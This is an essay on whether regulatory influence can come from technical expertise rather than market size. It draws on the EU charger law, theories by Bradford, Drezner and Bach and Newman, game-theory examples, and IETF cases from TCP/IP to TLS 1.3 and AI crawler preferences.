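# Can regulatory influence come from technical expertise rather than market size?

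## Regulatory influence, market size and expertise

Regulatory influence is the ability of a government or other rule-making body to shape rules and conduct outside its own territory. Scholars have mostly explained it by market size, meaning a jurisdiction's share of an industry's customers or revenue. Companies that want to sell in a large market accept its conditions and often follow them elsewhere. A smaller group of scholars gives more weight to expertise, arguing that people sometimes adopt a rule because its makers understand the subject better than they do. The distinction matters most to countries with small markets, such as the United Kingdom, where a government institute tests advanced AI models, mostly from foreign companies.

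The EU's rules on charging ports show how market size can give a regulator influence. The Council of the EU approved the law in October 2022. It required new phones, tablets, cameras and headphones sold in the EU to support USB-C charging from 28 December 2024, and laptops from 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024). Apple, which used its own Lightning connector, had opposed the law. Asked that October whether the iPhone would change, Apple's marketing chief Greg Joswiak said, "obviously, we'll have to comply; we have no choice", TechSpot reported. Eleven months later, Apple unveiled the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port, according to DW's *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law* (2023). The law applied only to devices sold in the EU, but Table.Media's *Common charger* (2023) described a worldwide change in Apple's charging technology.

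The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cannot deny anyone access to customers or fine them. It is an open association of engineers who volunteer as individuals and publish the technical rules by which computers on the internet communicate. Alvestrand (2004) explained in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* that a standard offers people who want to do a thing "the description of how to do it", and that the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. Even networks with no link to the public internet use one such standard, the Internet Protocol, which is the common format for sending data between networks. Encryption has spread almost as far. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter in a regular survey of the web, found that more than 98.8% of requests from mobile devices now travel over HTTPS, which relies on an IETF protocol called TLS. Browser makers helped by choosing to try the encrypted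 connection first and often to warn users when a site lacked one, according to the survey.

### Influence over firms and over governments

Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, define regulatory influence as a jurisdiction's ability "to move international market regulation closer to its ideal point", meaning the rule it would choose if it could decide alone. Technical bodies such as the IETF are not jurisdictions, so the definition needs to be broader to include them, and to include influence on what firms do as well as on what the law requires.

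Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls the effect de facto when firms follow EU rules in countries that have not changed their own law, and de jure when governments write those rules into their law. Governments often do this because exporters that already pay to comply lobby for their local competitors to have to pay too.

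European cosmetics rules have spread through both foreign legislation and companies' own decisions. In 2003, the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted legislation that essentially copied the European rules, down to the lists of permitted and banned ingredients (Bach and Newman, *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, 2008). The United States did not follow, but many American firms reformulated their products anyway because one recipe for the whole world was cheaper than several.

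A government's reasons for copying a rule are harder to identify than a firm's. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a think tank critical of EU regulation, cites research in which governments adopted European-style privacy rules to keep market access and political favour. Bradford described another possible motive in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). She said EU rules make attractive templates because the EU has experience and expertise, offers technical help, and drafts precise, detailed rules in many languages, so a country with a less skilled administration can in effect outsource the work. Both motives could apply to the same statute. The copied text looks the same whether the government feared for its exports or trusted the drafters, so one can't infer from imitation alone that expertise was the reason.

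### The case for market size

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, attributed regulatory influence to market size in his book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarised in Cato Unbound (2007). He wrote that governments that regulate large markets "will establish the rules that other actors will follow". He counted two such great powers, the United States and the European Union, and argued that agreement between them is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules on any issue. In his account, whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, meaning what their own producers and consumers would lose by giving up their existing rules.

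In the late 1990s, after a run of crises, both powers wanted stricter financial regulation. They worked through a small club, the Financial Stability Forum, rather than through bodies where developing countries could slow them down. On genetically modified crops, compromise would have demanded too much of farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups, so the two powers deadlocked and the rest of the world split between them.

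In Drezner's account, smaller states and private groups can affect the process but not the outcome. A coalition of weak states may block a proposal at the United Nations, but strong states then pursue it elsewhere. He writes that the Americans and Europeans created ICANN, the private body that manages domain names, when the UN's telecommunications agency looked like an obstacle to their plans for the internet.

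Drezner argues that the great powers expected large gains and low adjustment costs from common internet rules, so they chose to leave management to private actors. He says that where the internet affected privacy or free speech, they kept control and fought for their own rules. If he is right, the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hold authority that the great powers delegated and could take back. However, almost any success by a technical body can be described afterwards as delegation, so the argument is persuasive only where there is evidence of what the great powers wanted before the experts began work.

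Bradford agrees that power starts with the market and denies that it ends there. China and Japan have large economies too, and neither sets the world's rules as the EU does. She gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to do so on its own:

1. It has a large market that exporters cannot easily replace. Korean and Japanese carmakers, who sell heavily in Europe, adapted to the EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals. American carmakers sold almost nothing there and largely ignored them.
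2. It has regulatory capacity, that is, institutions able to write rules and enforce them. EU member states have kept their powers over corporate taxation, which limits what the EU can export in that field.
3. It prefers strict rules, since a lax one gives nobody a reason to change. American consumer and environmental rules led the world until the 1980s, after which European rules became the stricter ones.
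4. It regulates inelastic targets, meaning things that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while a European tax on financial transactions might simply send the trading to other financial centres.
5. The firm's conduct is non-divisible: keeping different standards for different markets is impossible or doesn't pay. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal, but nobody can merge two companies in one continent only. Wages are the opposite case, because an employer can easily pay different rates in different countries.

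When the first four conditions hold, foreign firms comply inside the strict market. The local rule becomes a global one only if non-divisibility holds too. Apple could have kept selling Lightning iPhones outside Europe, but presumably judged that making two versions was not worth the trouble.

Bradford and Drezner disagree about what happens when jurisdictions with large markets favor different rules. Drezner expects rival standards, while Bradford expects the stricter standard to prevail wherever her conditions hold. For a small country, this disagreement matters less than their shared premise that regulatory influence requires a large market. A small country can hire good regulators, write strict rules and regulate targets that can't easily move elsewhere, but it can't give itself several hundred million affluent consumers.

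### Why size needs regulatory capacity

Bach and Newman argue that a big market is latent power that somebody has to activate. Market power here means the influence a jurisdiction gains by making access to its market conditional on following its rules. The threat of losing access is credible only if foreign firms and governments expect the regulator to notice a breach and act on it. Market size determines how much they stand to lose, but the likelihood of losing it depends on the regulator.

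Regulatory capacity is their name for that second factor: the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules. It has three parts. Expertise covers the trained staff, budget and experience needed to spot a problem, devise a solution and check that firms follow it. Coherence means that one agency clearly speaks for the jurisdiction, without rivals at home pulling the other way. Statutory sanctioning authority is the legal power to punish, most directly by shutting a foreign firm out of the market. The parts multiply:

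capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning authority

Because the scores for expertise, coherence and authority are multiplied, a zero on any one makes regulatory capacity zero. In an invented example, a regulator scoring 0.7 on expertise, 0.7 on coherence and 0.3 on authority has a capacity of about 0.15, while one scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 has about 0.23. The second regulator has more capacity despite having less expertise. Bach and Newman sketch such a pair to argue that legal power can outweigh knowledge.

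Their evidence comes from two industries. In securities, the US market was almost five times the size of Europe's main markets combined in the early 1980s and less than twice their size by 1991. Over those years the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pressed other countries to adopt its ban on insider trading, the use of confidential information to trade shares, even though American influence should have faded judging by market size alone. The SEC suggested excluding investors who hid behind foreign secrecy laws, then negotiated cooperation agreements with foreign authorities. In 1980, 11 of 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading; by 1998, 83 of 97 did. European influence grew only around the turn of the century, when the ratio of market sizes had settled but European states had built independent agencies and learned to coordinate them.

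Nearly thirty countries came to follow the European model of data privacy, although Europe's online market was much smaller than that of the United States. In 2000 the United States accounted for nearly three quarters of the world's online consumer sales and Europe for about an eighth, according to figures Bach and Newman cite. Europe had data protection agencies that could block transfers of personal data, while the United States had no privacy regulator. The United States prevailed only over airline passenger records, where its customs officials could stop the flights.

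The securities case is the more persuasive of the two. Online sales are a poor measure of Europe's leverage in 2000, because a ban on data transfers would have hurt banks, airlines and every other firm with European customers, and that market was large. Both cases help explain why one large jurisdiction prevails over another. Neither includes a small jurisdiction that prevailed through skill, and the theory gives no reason to expect one. Its central hypothesis is that capacity lets a jurisdiction activate the power "vested in its market size". In this theory, expertise is part of how market size becomes influence, so it can do little for a jurisdiction with a small market.

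Bach and Newman acknowledge that their account leaves out cases of pure coordination, where nobody's interests conflict and nobody has to apply pressure. Much of what the IETF does may fall there, because each party wants to follow a data format as long as the others do, whereas each would rather escape a capital requirement or a safety test. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) described private bodies so established in their fields that whatever standard they produce becomes the global rule. According to the publisher's account of Buthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers*, a country's influence inside such bodies depends on whether its own standard-setters supply timely information and speak with a single voice, not on its economic power. Some scholars of corporate tax negotiations make a similar claim for poorer states. Buthe and Mattli's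 finding includes two of Bach and Newman's three parts, expertise and coherence, but not the power to punish.

### Expertise and its neighbours

From here on, expertise means knowledge, methods of measurement and skilled people that others lack and recognise as sound. Knowledge won't persuade others unless they trust it, and it gives no advantage if everyone has it. Newman and Posner similarly argue in *Putting the EU in Its Place* that a regulator's capacity matters only relative to that of other powers. Bach and Newman's indicators (budget, professional staff and years in existence) measure the resources that go into expertise rather than expertise itself.

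Several other sources of influence can be mistaken for expertise. Legal authority is the easiest to distinguish from it, at least in principle. The SEC had excellent securities lawyers, but Swiss bankers had to worry that those lawyers could restrict their access to New York.

It is harder to tell whether a regulator's reputation comes from expertise or market size. A former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2001 that the agency had long provided the "gold standard" in public health for the world. The FDA was rigorous, but foreign drug companies knew this because they had to pass its tests to sell to Americans, and Bach and Newman report that most feared it far more than their own regulators. A reputation that begins with market power can later persuade people over whom the regulator has no such power, and it can outlast the competence that earned it.

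Moving first is a third possible source of influence. Newman and Posner treat first-mover agenda setting as a separate strategy from exporting rules. Whoever writes the first workable text supplies the draft that everyone else amends, which takes speed and perhaps only moderate skill. British hopes for regulatory influence often rest on moving first. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes a "Brit Effect" in which the UK's early moves on subjects such as AI and gene editing oblige larger players to respond. It adds that Britain lacks the market power to enforce compliance when it tries to restrict technology companies.

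Finally, a country may control something others cannot do without. After the Second World War, airliners had to land often to refuel, and many of the convenient places to do so were British. Control of these places, rather than any expertise its officials had, gave Britain an edge over the United States in negotiating the rules of civil aviation. Britain lost that edge once aircraft could fly further.

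### A test for expertise

Because these sources of influence mix, a rule's adoption can be credited to expertise only if the body that wrote it had a small market of its own, no large power already wanted the rule, and those who adopted it could have refused.

A small market rules out the explanation that adopters were protecting their sales. The condition about large powers answers Drezner, since a body may only be recording what Washington and Brussels had already agreed. Adopters' freedom to refuse rules out legal compulsion and dependence on indispensable inputs. This has to mean that they could refuse without unbearable consequences, because Apple could technically have refused USB-C by leaving Europe.

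Most of the cases so far cannot show whether expertise alone produces regulatory influence. The charger law, the SEC's campaign, the spread of European cosmetics rules and the FDA all had enormous markets behind them, and the British refuelling stops gave Britain influence because airlines had nowhere else to land. Expertise may still have contributed. The FDA would have had less influence with worse scientists, but we cannot tell from its case what its scientists would have achieved with a market the size of Denmark's.

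The test is less good at ruling out reputation or moving first as the source of influence, since people may freely follow a small body only because it is famous or early. Ruling these out requires evidence of whether adopters examined the body's work and whether they stayed with it once an alternative appeared.

The IETF is the strongest of these examples of influence from expertise. It has no market of its own, and nobody fined the networks that ignored its early protocols. Refusing now has much worse consequences, because a network that rejects the Internet Protocol cuts itself off from nearly everyone, but that pressure comes from other users, not from the engineers. It is still disputed whether the large powers already wanted what the engineers wrote or merely had no objection to it.

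## Rules everyone wants to share and rules someone must pay for

The IETF's success is easier to interpret if we consider what people give up by adopting its rules. A network that follows the Internet Protocol gives up very little and can connect to everyone else who follows it. This is a coordination rule, which each party wants to follow as long as the others do. A bank that holds more capital than its rivals gives up some profit, and it would usually prefer that only the rivals did so. A capital requirement is therefore a costly rule, which each party would rather break even if the others keep it. Expertise can do much more to get a coordination rule adopted than a costly one.

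The distinction owes much to the political scientist Arthur Stein, whose *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) reprinted an argument from 1982 about why governments bind themselves to common rules. Sometimes they mainly want to avoid an outcome that all of them dislike, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller having no language in common. Stein calls the remedy coordination, and a convention is enough, such as the rule that international flights can always fall back on English. In other cases, such as arms control, each government would gain by cheating on an arrangement that benefits them all. Stein calls the remedy collaboration, which requires a definition of cheating and a way to catch it.

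### Why a recommendation can be enough

Suppose two companies must choose between technical standards A and B, and their equipment works together only if they choose the same one. The first company's products are already close to A, and the second's to B. The table gives invented payoffs, with the first company's gain listed first.

| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
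| **First company uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First company uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A mismatch is the worst result for both sides. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, and most accounts blamed a contractor for leaving one set of figures in English units while NASA's laboratory worked in metric (Mattli and Büthe 2003, *Setting International Standards*).

Now suppose an engineering body that both companies trust recommends A. The first company is happy to agree. The second would have preferred B, but if it expects the first to use A, it will choose A too, because A earns it 2 and B would earn it nothing. Neither company then has a reason to switch.

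The second company doesn't need to be certain that the first will choose A. If it thinks the probability is *p*, then A is worth 2*p* to it and B is worth 3(1 − *p*), so A is the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.6. The engineers only have to raise *p* above 0.6. They can then settle the standard without a market or any power to punish, and in doing so they also decide that the first company gains 3 and the second only 2.

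This doesn't prove that others followed them because of their knowledge. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) describes a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. Even the drivers he holds back longest obey, because they too benefit when the jam clears. He has "only the power of suggestion", and he needn't know more about traffic than they do. A coordination rule can therefore spread from a body that is merely visible and early. Expertise matters more when several bodies make rival suggestions, or when one of the standards on offer works badly and only a specialist can tell.

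Coordination rules also need little policing. Stein points out that a party that departs from one has no reason to hide it, because it openly accepts some loss in the hope that the others will switch to the standard it prefers.

### Why a costly rule needs a penalty

Some rules require countries to give something up. Suppose two countries that fish the same sea agree on a catch limit. If both keep to it, each gains 3. If only one overfishes, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. If both overfish, each gains 1. The table shows one country's gains.

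| The other country | Keep the limit | Overfish | Overfish and lose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **keeps the limit** | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **overfishes** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without the loss in the last column, overfishing gives a country 1 more than restraint, whatever the other country does. Even if a respected marine biologist convinces both governments that they would be better off with 3 than with 1, each still gains by overfishing. The recommendation changes nothing because neither government lacked information that mattered to its choice.

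A penalty of 2 for overfishing makes keeping the limit the better choice whatever the other country does. If the other country keeps the limit, a country now gets 2 from overfishing and 3 from keeping the limit. If the other country overfishes, it gets −1 from overfishing and 0 from keeping the limit. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if it were certain to follow.

Penalties are seldom certain. Schelling writes that enforcement depends on having an authority that can punish and on being able to tell when punishment is due. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q* and the penalty is 2, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds the gain of 1 from the breach only if they catch more than half of all breaches. Better inspectors could therefore make the penalty effective by raising the detection rate from 30% to 90%. But if the penalty is zero, even perfect detection deters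 no one. Similarly, Bach and Newman's formula gives zero regulatory capacity to a regulator without sanctioning authority.

Governments have no court above them that can reliably impose such penalties, but they can retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, where each side leaves the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own otherwise. In the fishing case, a country that overfishes gains an extra 1 this year, but if the other country then abandons the limit for good, the first gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year.

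Good monitoring helps here too, since nobody can retaliate against a breach they haven't noticed. Stein doubts that repeated dealings are enough when the stakes are high, because each government fears being exploited. Retaliation also requires something to withhold, and a body whose only asset is its knowledge of fish has very little to withhold.

### When the harm comes back to the rule-breaker

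Suppose the biologists now discover that the extra fish come from a stock that breeds in the overfishing country's own bay, and that taking them reduces that country's later catches by 2. Neither government knew this. The last column of the table now applies without any penalty, and both countries keep the limit. Nobody has to inspect the boats, because a country that cheats in secret still loses the later catches.

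Here expertise replaced enforcement by correcting a mistake. The rule had seemed to be against the governments' interests only because they had miscalculated what they stood to lose. This works only if they believe the finding and the loss still exceeds 1 after they allow for doubt and delay. A minister who expects to leave office next year may care little about catches in ten years.

If the breeding ground is in a third country's bay, the science is equally good and the loss is still 2, but it falls on people who aren't making the decision. The two fishing countries are back to their original payoffs, so overfishing again yields 1 more than restraint. Unless they care about the third country, the discovery won't change what they do. It gives the third country a reason to demand a penalty and some evidence to support the demand, but not the means to impose one.

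Most real harms fall partly on the party that causes them and partly on others. Compliance without a penalty then depends on the part that comes back:

share of the harm borne by the rule-breaker × total harm > gain from breaking the rule

If a party gains 1 by breaking a rule and causes a total harm of 2, it must bear more than half of that harm to end up worse off. If the total harm is 10 but the party bears only a twentieth of it, it loses 0.5 and still comes out ahead. A party can therefore have an incentive to break a rule even when the total harm is very large. The same calculation applies to a company that trains AI models, whose incentive to avoid releasing an unsafe model depends partly on how much of the damage would fall on the company itself.

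### Radio, disease and dirty air

Some rules change category. Radio frequencies began as a coordination problem, since two stations on the same frequency drown each other out. According to Stein, international meetings reserved parts of the spectrum for particular uses. Countries then claimed free frequencies within those parts and registered the claims with an international board. The Soviet Union searched the shortwave band for unused frequencies and broadcast propaganda on them, and nobody objected.

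The system worked while there was room. As the number of countries grew, the band became crowded, and developing countries demanded more of it. For some of them, Stein writes, having no station was now the worst outcome. They preferred interference, hoping that the other broadcaster would eventually give up.

Precise measurements of the interference would not have changed their minds, because they already knew about it and were counting on it. Established broadcasters presumably still liked the old rule, which had become a burden only for the countries it shut out. A technical body can lose influence this way without making a mistake.

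Quarantine rules, by contrast, became easier to agree on. In the mid-nineteenth century they differed enormously between countries, and governments used them against competitors under the pretext of health. Then researchers identified the microbes behind diseases such as cholera and traced yellow fever to mosquitoes and plague to rat fleas. Stein argues that these discoveries changed what governments wanted and gave them a scientific basis for agreement.

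Disease harms the country that lets it in as well as the neighbours it spreads to, so a government that learned how plague travelled had its own reason to worry about rats on ships. Self-interest is a weaker motive when a measure mainly protects others, as when a port announces an outbreak so that its neighbours can prepare, and loses trade as a result. Stein's brief account doesn't separate the effect of the new medical knowledge from other reasons for agreeing. He adds that disputes can continue despite good science, citing Japan's reaction in 1981 to California's spraying against the Mediterranean fruit fly.

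Air pollution is a harder case because much of the harm crosses borders. Fearon lists the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer among agreements that scientific consensus may have made possible by showing leaders what they could gain.

In the fishing example, suppose scientists discover that each breach causes a further harm of 2, of which the rule-breaker bears 0.5 and the other country 1.5. If both countries break the rule, each now ends up with −1 instead of 1, so the advantage of both keeping it doubles from 2 to 4. But a country that breaks it alone gets 3.5, against 3 if both keep it, so the rule still doesn't enforce itself. The discovery would mainly make both governments more willing to set up a penalty.

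Fearon thinks it is a mistake to sort whole subjects into coordination problems and enforcement problems. He argues that nearly every agreement begins with bargaining over which of many possible deals to adopt, and that most then need monitoring and enforcement. Air traffic guidelines are among the few that are largely self-enforcing. Expecting a deal to last can make it easier to enforce but harder to reach, because governments have more to lose by cheating on it and more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

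This objection seems right, and the distinction becomes more useful if we apply it to each stage of an agreement instead of to whole subjects. Experts can suggest terms at the first stage and detect breaches at the second, but the penalty has to come from somewhere else.

### Who decides which standard wins

Even at the first stage, experts may have less influence than the game with standards A and B suggests. In a 1991 article, Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, examined the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation. He found that states mostly fought over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the game, the two matching outcomes, (3, 2) and (2, 3), both lie on this frontier. Krasner explains the choice between such points by the states' interests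 and relative power.

If the second company is big enough, it can announce that it will build everything to standard B. The first company gets 2 by following and 0 by holding out, so it follows, whatever the engineers recommended. Stein imagines a junction where Cadillacs always go first and Volkswagens always wait, which he calls "coordination for the powerful". Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls that Jack Knight used the same kind of game to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think. On this view, an expert recommendation succeeds when the stronger party already liked it. This is close to Drezner's claim about the great powers, but applied to the rules where expertise looked strongest.

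Büthe and Mattli's *Standards for global markets* (2010) examines ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (its counterpart for electrical goods), two private organisations that together write about 80% of the world's shared product standards. The United States and Europe are about equally powerful, so if power decided the outcome, their firms should fare about equally well. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Among the Europeans, 93% agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of the Americans. American firms also reported more often that the first proposal for a new standard differed from what they were already doing.

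Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap between American and European firms to how standard-setting is organised at home, as they do in *The New Global Rulers*. European countries usually have one national standards body each, while several hundred American bodies compete and offer news of coming international standards as a member benefit. Early news matters because ISO and IEC settle a standard's scope early and rarely reopen it. Firms also need technical knowledge, since committees can overrule an objection that comes without technical reasons. But the survey is also evidence against the idea that engineers simply search for the best solution, because American firms should then have been as content as European ones.

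So between equals, power doesn't determine who gets the 3. The survey covered two large powers, so it doesn't show whether a small country could do as well against a large one. It also recorded what firms thought of the process, which is only indirect evidence of who gained from the standards. And ISO and IEC don't rely on persuasion alone. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base regulations on international standards where possible, and American firms that ignore those standards risk losing customers in markets such as India and Brazil.

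*Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) instead questions whether the parties were on the frontier. Sebenius notes that Krasner would have to show that no available arrangement was better for everyone, which is hard to believe given the strife and inefficiency in global communications at the time. If an engineer can design a standard C that gives both companies 4, they have much less to fight about. Sebenius concludes that power and knowledge are not rival explanations, because what the parties know affects which deals they think are possible.

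This leaves experts more room than Krasner does, as long as a standard C exists. Nobody has found one for electrical plugs. Countries with the same household voltage still use different sockets, and a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. Büthe and Mattli report that no plug at least as safe as the existing ones fits the sockets of more than a few countries.

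## Internet standards written by engineers

Unlike electrical plugs, computer networks came to share a common design. In the 1970s, machines from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data. Today nearly all computers follow protocols (shared rules for formatting and sending data) that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains. The IETF, founded in 1986, can't make anyone follow them, so if expertise alone can spread rules anywhere, it should be able to here.

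### From draft to standard

Anyone can propose a standard by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official status and expires after six months unless someone revises it. Individuals submit more than 1,000 a year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) by Alissa Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021. A draft starts to matter when a working group adopts it. Working groups are made up of volunteers who debate one subject on a public mailing list and at occasional meetings.

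*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the remaining steps. When the working group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to a steering group of senior engineers, who announce a last call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may object. If the steering group then decides the work is good enough, the IETF publishes it as a Proposed Standard in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Under Bradner's rules, a specification could advance beyond that level only after engineers had built at least two independent versions that worked together, and it had to drop any feature that nobody had shown working in both. The IETF merged the top two of the three levels in 2011, and in July 2026 a replacement for the whole document was in last call, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

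IETF participants like to quote Dave Clark, an internet pioneer who told a meeting in 1992 that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains what rough consensus means. The chair of a working group asks whether anyone has a technical objection that the group has not properly considered, rather than counting supporters. If five people warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers them, a hundred messages of support don't amount to consensus.

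Having more supporters doesn't settle a technical dispute. Resnick imagines an engineer who loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in. The chair asks each of them for a new technical reason, gets none, and may declare consensus against them. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which lets them gauge opinion without counting votes.

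A procedure in which people weigh reasons instead of counting votes gives technical expertise about as much influence as any institution can. The IETF follows this procedure less strictly in practice, and Resnick wrote partly because he thought it was slipping into majority rule.

The "running code" half of the creed also favours people who have already built something. In another of his examples, the group keeps a clumsy protocol over an elegant one because its members already have a lot of similar code and don't want to risk an untested design. That is sensible engineering, but it means influence depends partly on being early as well as on being right.

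### How TCP/IP beat the protocols that governments chose

The internet's basic protocols are the Internet Protocol and TCP, which checks that data arrive complete and in order. Their main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that ISO began to develop in the late 1970s. The historian Andrew Russell (2006) describes their rivalry in *"Rough Consensus and Running Code" and the Internet-OSI Standards War*.

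European governments, computer manufacturers and telephone monopolies backed OSI. In 1985 a committee of the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move towards it too. In 1988 the US government issued a rule requiring federal agencies, starting in 1990, to specify OSI when they bought new networks. Agencies kept buying TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

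One explanation for OSI's defeat is that TCP/IP worked and was easy to get. The University of California at Berkeley included it in the version of the Unix operating system it distributed from 1983, and anyone could read the specifications for free, whereas ISO sold its documents. ISO's committees also had to satisfy companies with opposing plans, so they allowed several options at the same layer. As a result, two products could both follow OSI and still fail to communicate.

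Another explanation is American public money. The Defense Department's research agency paid for the design of TCP/IP and for Berkeley's version of it. The department also made every computer on its research network switch to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983, and the National Science Foundation then chose it for the network it built for universities. A third explanation is timing. By the time usable OSI products arrived, TCP/IP already had users, and each new user made it more attractive to others. Mark Lottor's surveys counted about 28,000 computers on the internet at the end of 1987 and more than a million by late 1992.

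The three explanations reinforce each other, and because the contest happened only once, nobody can measure how much each contributed. Money alone can't explain the result, because governments and companies also spent heavily on OSI. An early start can't explain it either, because IBM's network protocols, launched in 1974, ran on far more business networks than TCP/IP did in the early 1980s and still lost.

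The best evidence that working code persuaded adopters comes from outside the United States. European universities and laboratories were under no Pentagon orders to use TCP/IP, and their own governments favoured OSI. Many still chose TCP/IP because it reached them as software they could install. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened its first external TCP/IP connections in 1989.

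### When the engineers agree and the networks wait

In 1992, when the internet was running short of addresses, the IETF's own leaders nearly replaced the existing protocol with one from OSI. Participants revolted, partly because a senior board had proposed this without consulting them, and Clark made his remark about kings at the meeting that followed. The engineers then designed IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, and published it in December 1995.

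IPv4 has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and its central pool ran out in February 2011. IPv6 has more addresses than anyone could use. Yet in 2025, thirty years after the IPv6 standard was published, only 45% to 50% of Google's users connected over IPv6, according to the company's public counter.

Hardly any network operators dispute the engineers' diagnosis. But a computer with only a new address can't communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so a network that switches has to run both systems for years. A network that waits can instead have many customers share one old address.

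The recommendation to adopt IPv6 is still a coordination rule, in that everyone would be content if everyone moved, but it has to shift people from a standard they already share. Adoption went fastest where waiting was expensive. Indian mobile operators signed up hundreds of millions of customers after IPv4 addresses had run out, and India is now far ahead of Spain, where most users still lack IPv6.

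Forged addresses are a harder problem because a network that helps prevent them pays for equipment and staff time, while the benefit goes to people on other networks. Attackers can send data with a false return address, so that thousands of machines reply to a victim who never contacted them. In 2000 the IETF recommended a simple defence, in which each network checks that outgoing data carry one of its own addresses.

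Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, used volunteers' computers to test whether networks around the world would let out forged data. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested did. Most networks therefore followed the expert advice without the threat of a penalty, which is better than the fishing example would suggest. But an attacker only has to find one network that doesn't filter, and many still didn't after two decades of that advice.

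### The banks and TLS 1.3

There was an open fight over whether to weaken TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Older versions allowed a method called static RSA key exchange, in which the server's permanent key could unlock the secret for each session. Anyone who held that key could later read every session they had recorded. Banks used this inside their data centres to trace faults and watch for fraud, but a thief or a spy agency with the key could read the same traffic.

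While drafting TLS 1.3, the working group removed static RSA key exchange in 2014 and required servers to use fresh keys. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy, writing for a technology group run by large American financial companies, asked the working group to restore it. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer then at Royal Holloway in London, said no because the working group was trying to build a more secure internet, and added that the banks had come very late.

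Supporters of monitoring tried again with drafts that would have let a data centre reuse a key or let a third party read the traffic with both sides' consent. In March 2018 the chairs found no consensus to take up the consent proposal, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without either mechanism.

The banks' side then turned to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. Later in 2018 ETSI issued a variant in which the server keeps one key for a long time and shares it with monitoring equipment. ETSI first called it eTLS and renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name. An unmodified browser can connect to such a server.

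Chrome and Firefox adopted the IETF's version in 2018, and by 2025 about three quarters of the popular sites in a survey by Qualys, a security company, supported it. ETSI's variant has no comparable public use, and any use it gets is probably inside company networks, where outsiders can't easily count it.

The banks had money and a real operational need, but they failed to win approval from the IETF, which demanded technical reasons. They can still reuse keys inside their own data centres, and the IETF cannot stop them. Their choices matter less on the public web, because browser makers decide what browsers accept.

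### Telling AI crawlers what they may collect

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit which parts of it. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022, but obeying it is voluntary.

The format also identifies crawlers by name, but publishers increasingly care about what the crawlers are for. Many want to appear in search results without supplying training data for AI models, and until now they have had to write separate rules for each company's crawlers.

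In January 2025 the IETF chartered a working group, AI Preferences, to write a common vocabulary for preferences about how AI uses web content, and a way to attach those preferences to web pages. The group missed its first deadline, August 2025, and a later one, August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes how two camps failed to agree in July 2025 on a category for using content when a model answers a question, as opposed to when it is trained. Open Future is a think tank whose Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary.

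A working group last call then failed. In response, the group removed many of the disputed terms, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. The August 2026 text, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. Another version followed in September. Cooper reports that by early November the group had nearly settled the meaning of "AI training" and had provisionally agreed on "search", but still disagreed over answering questions.

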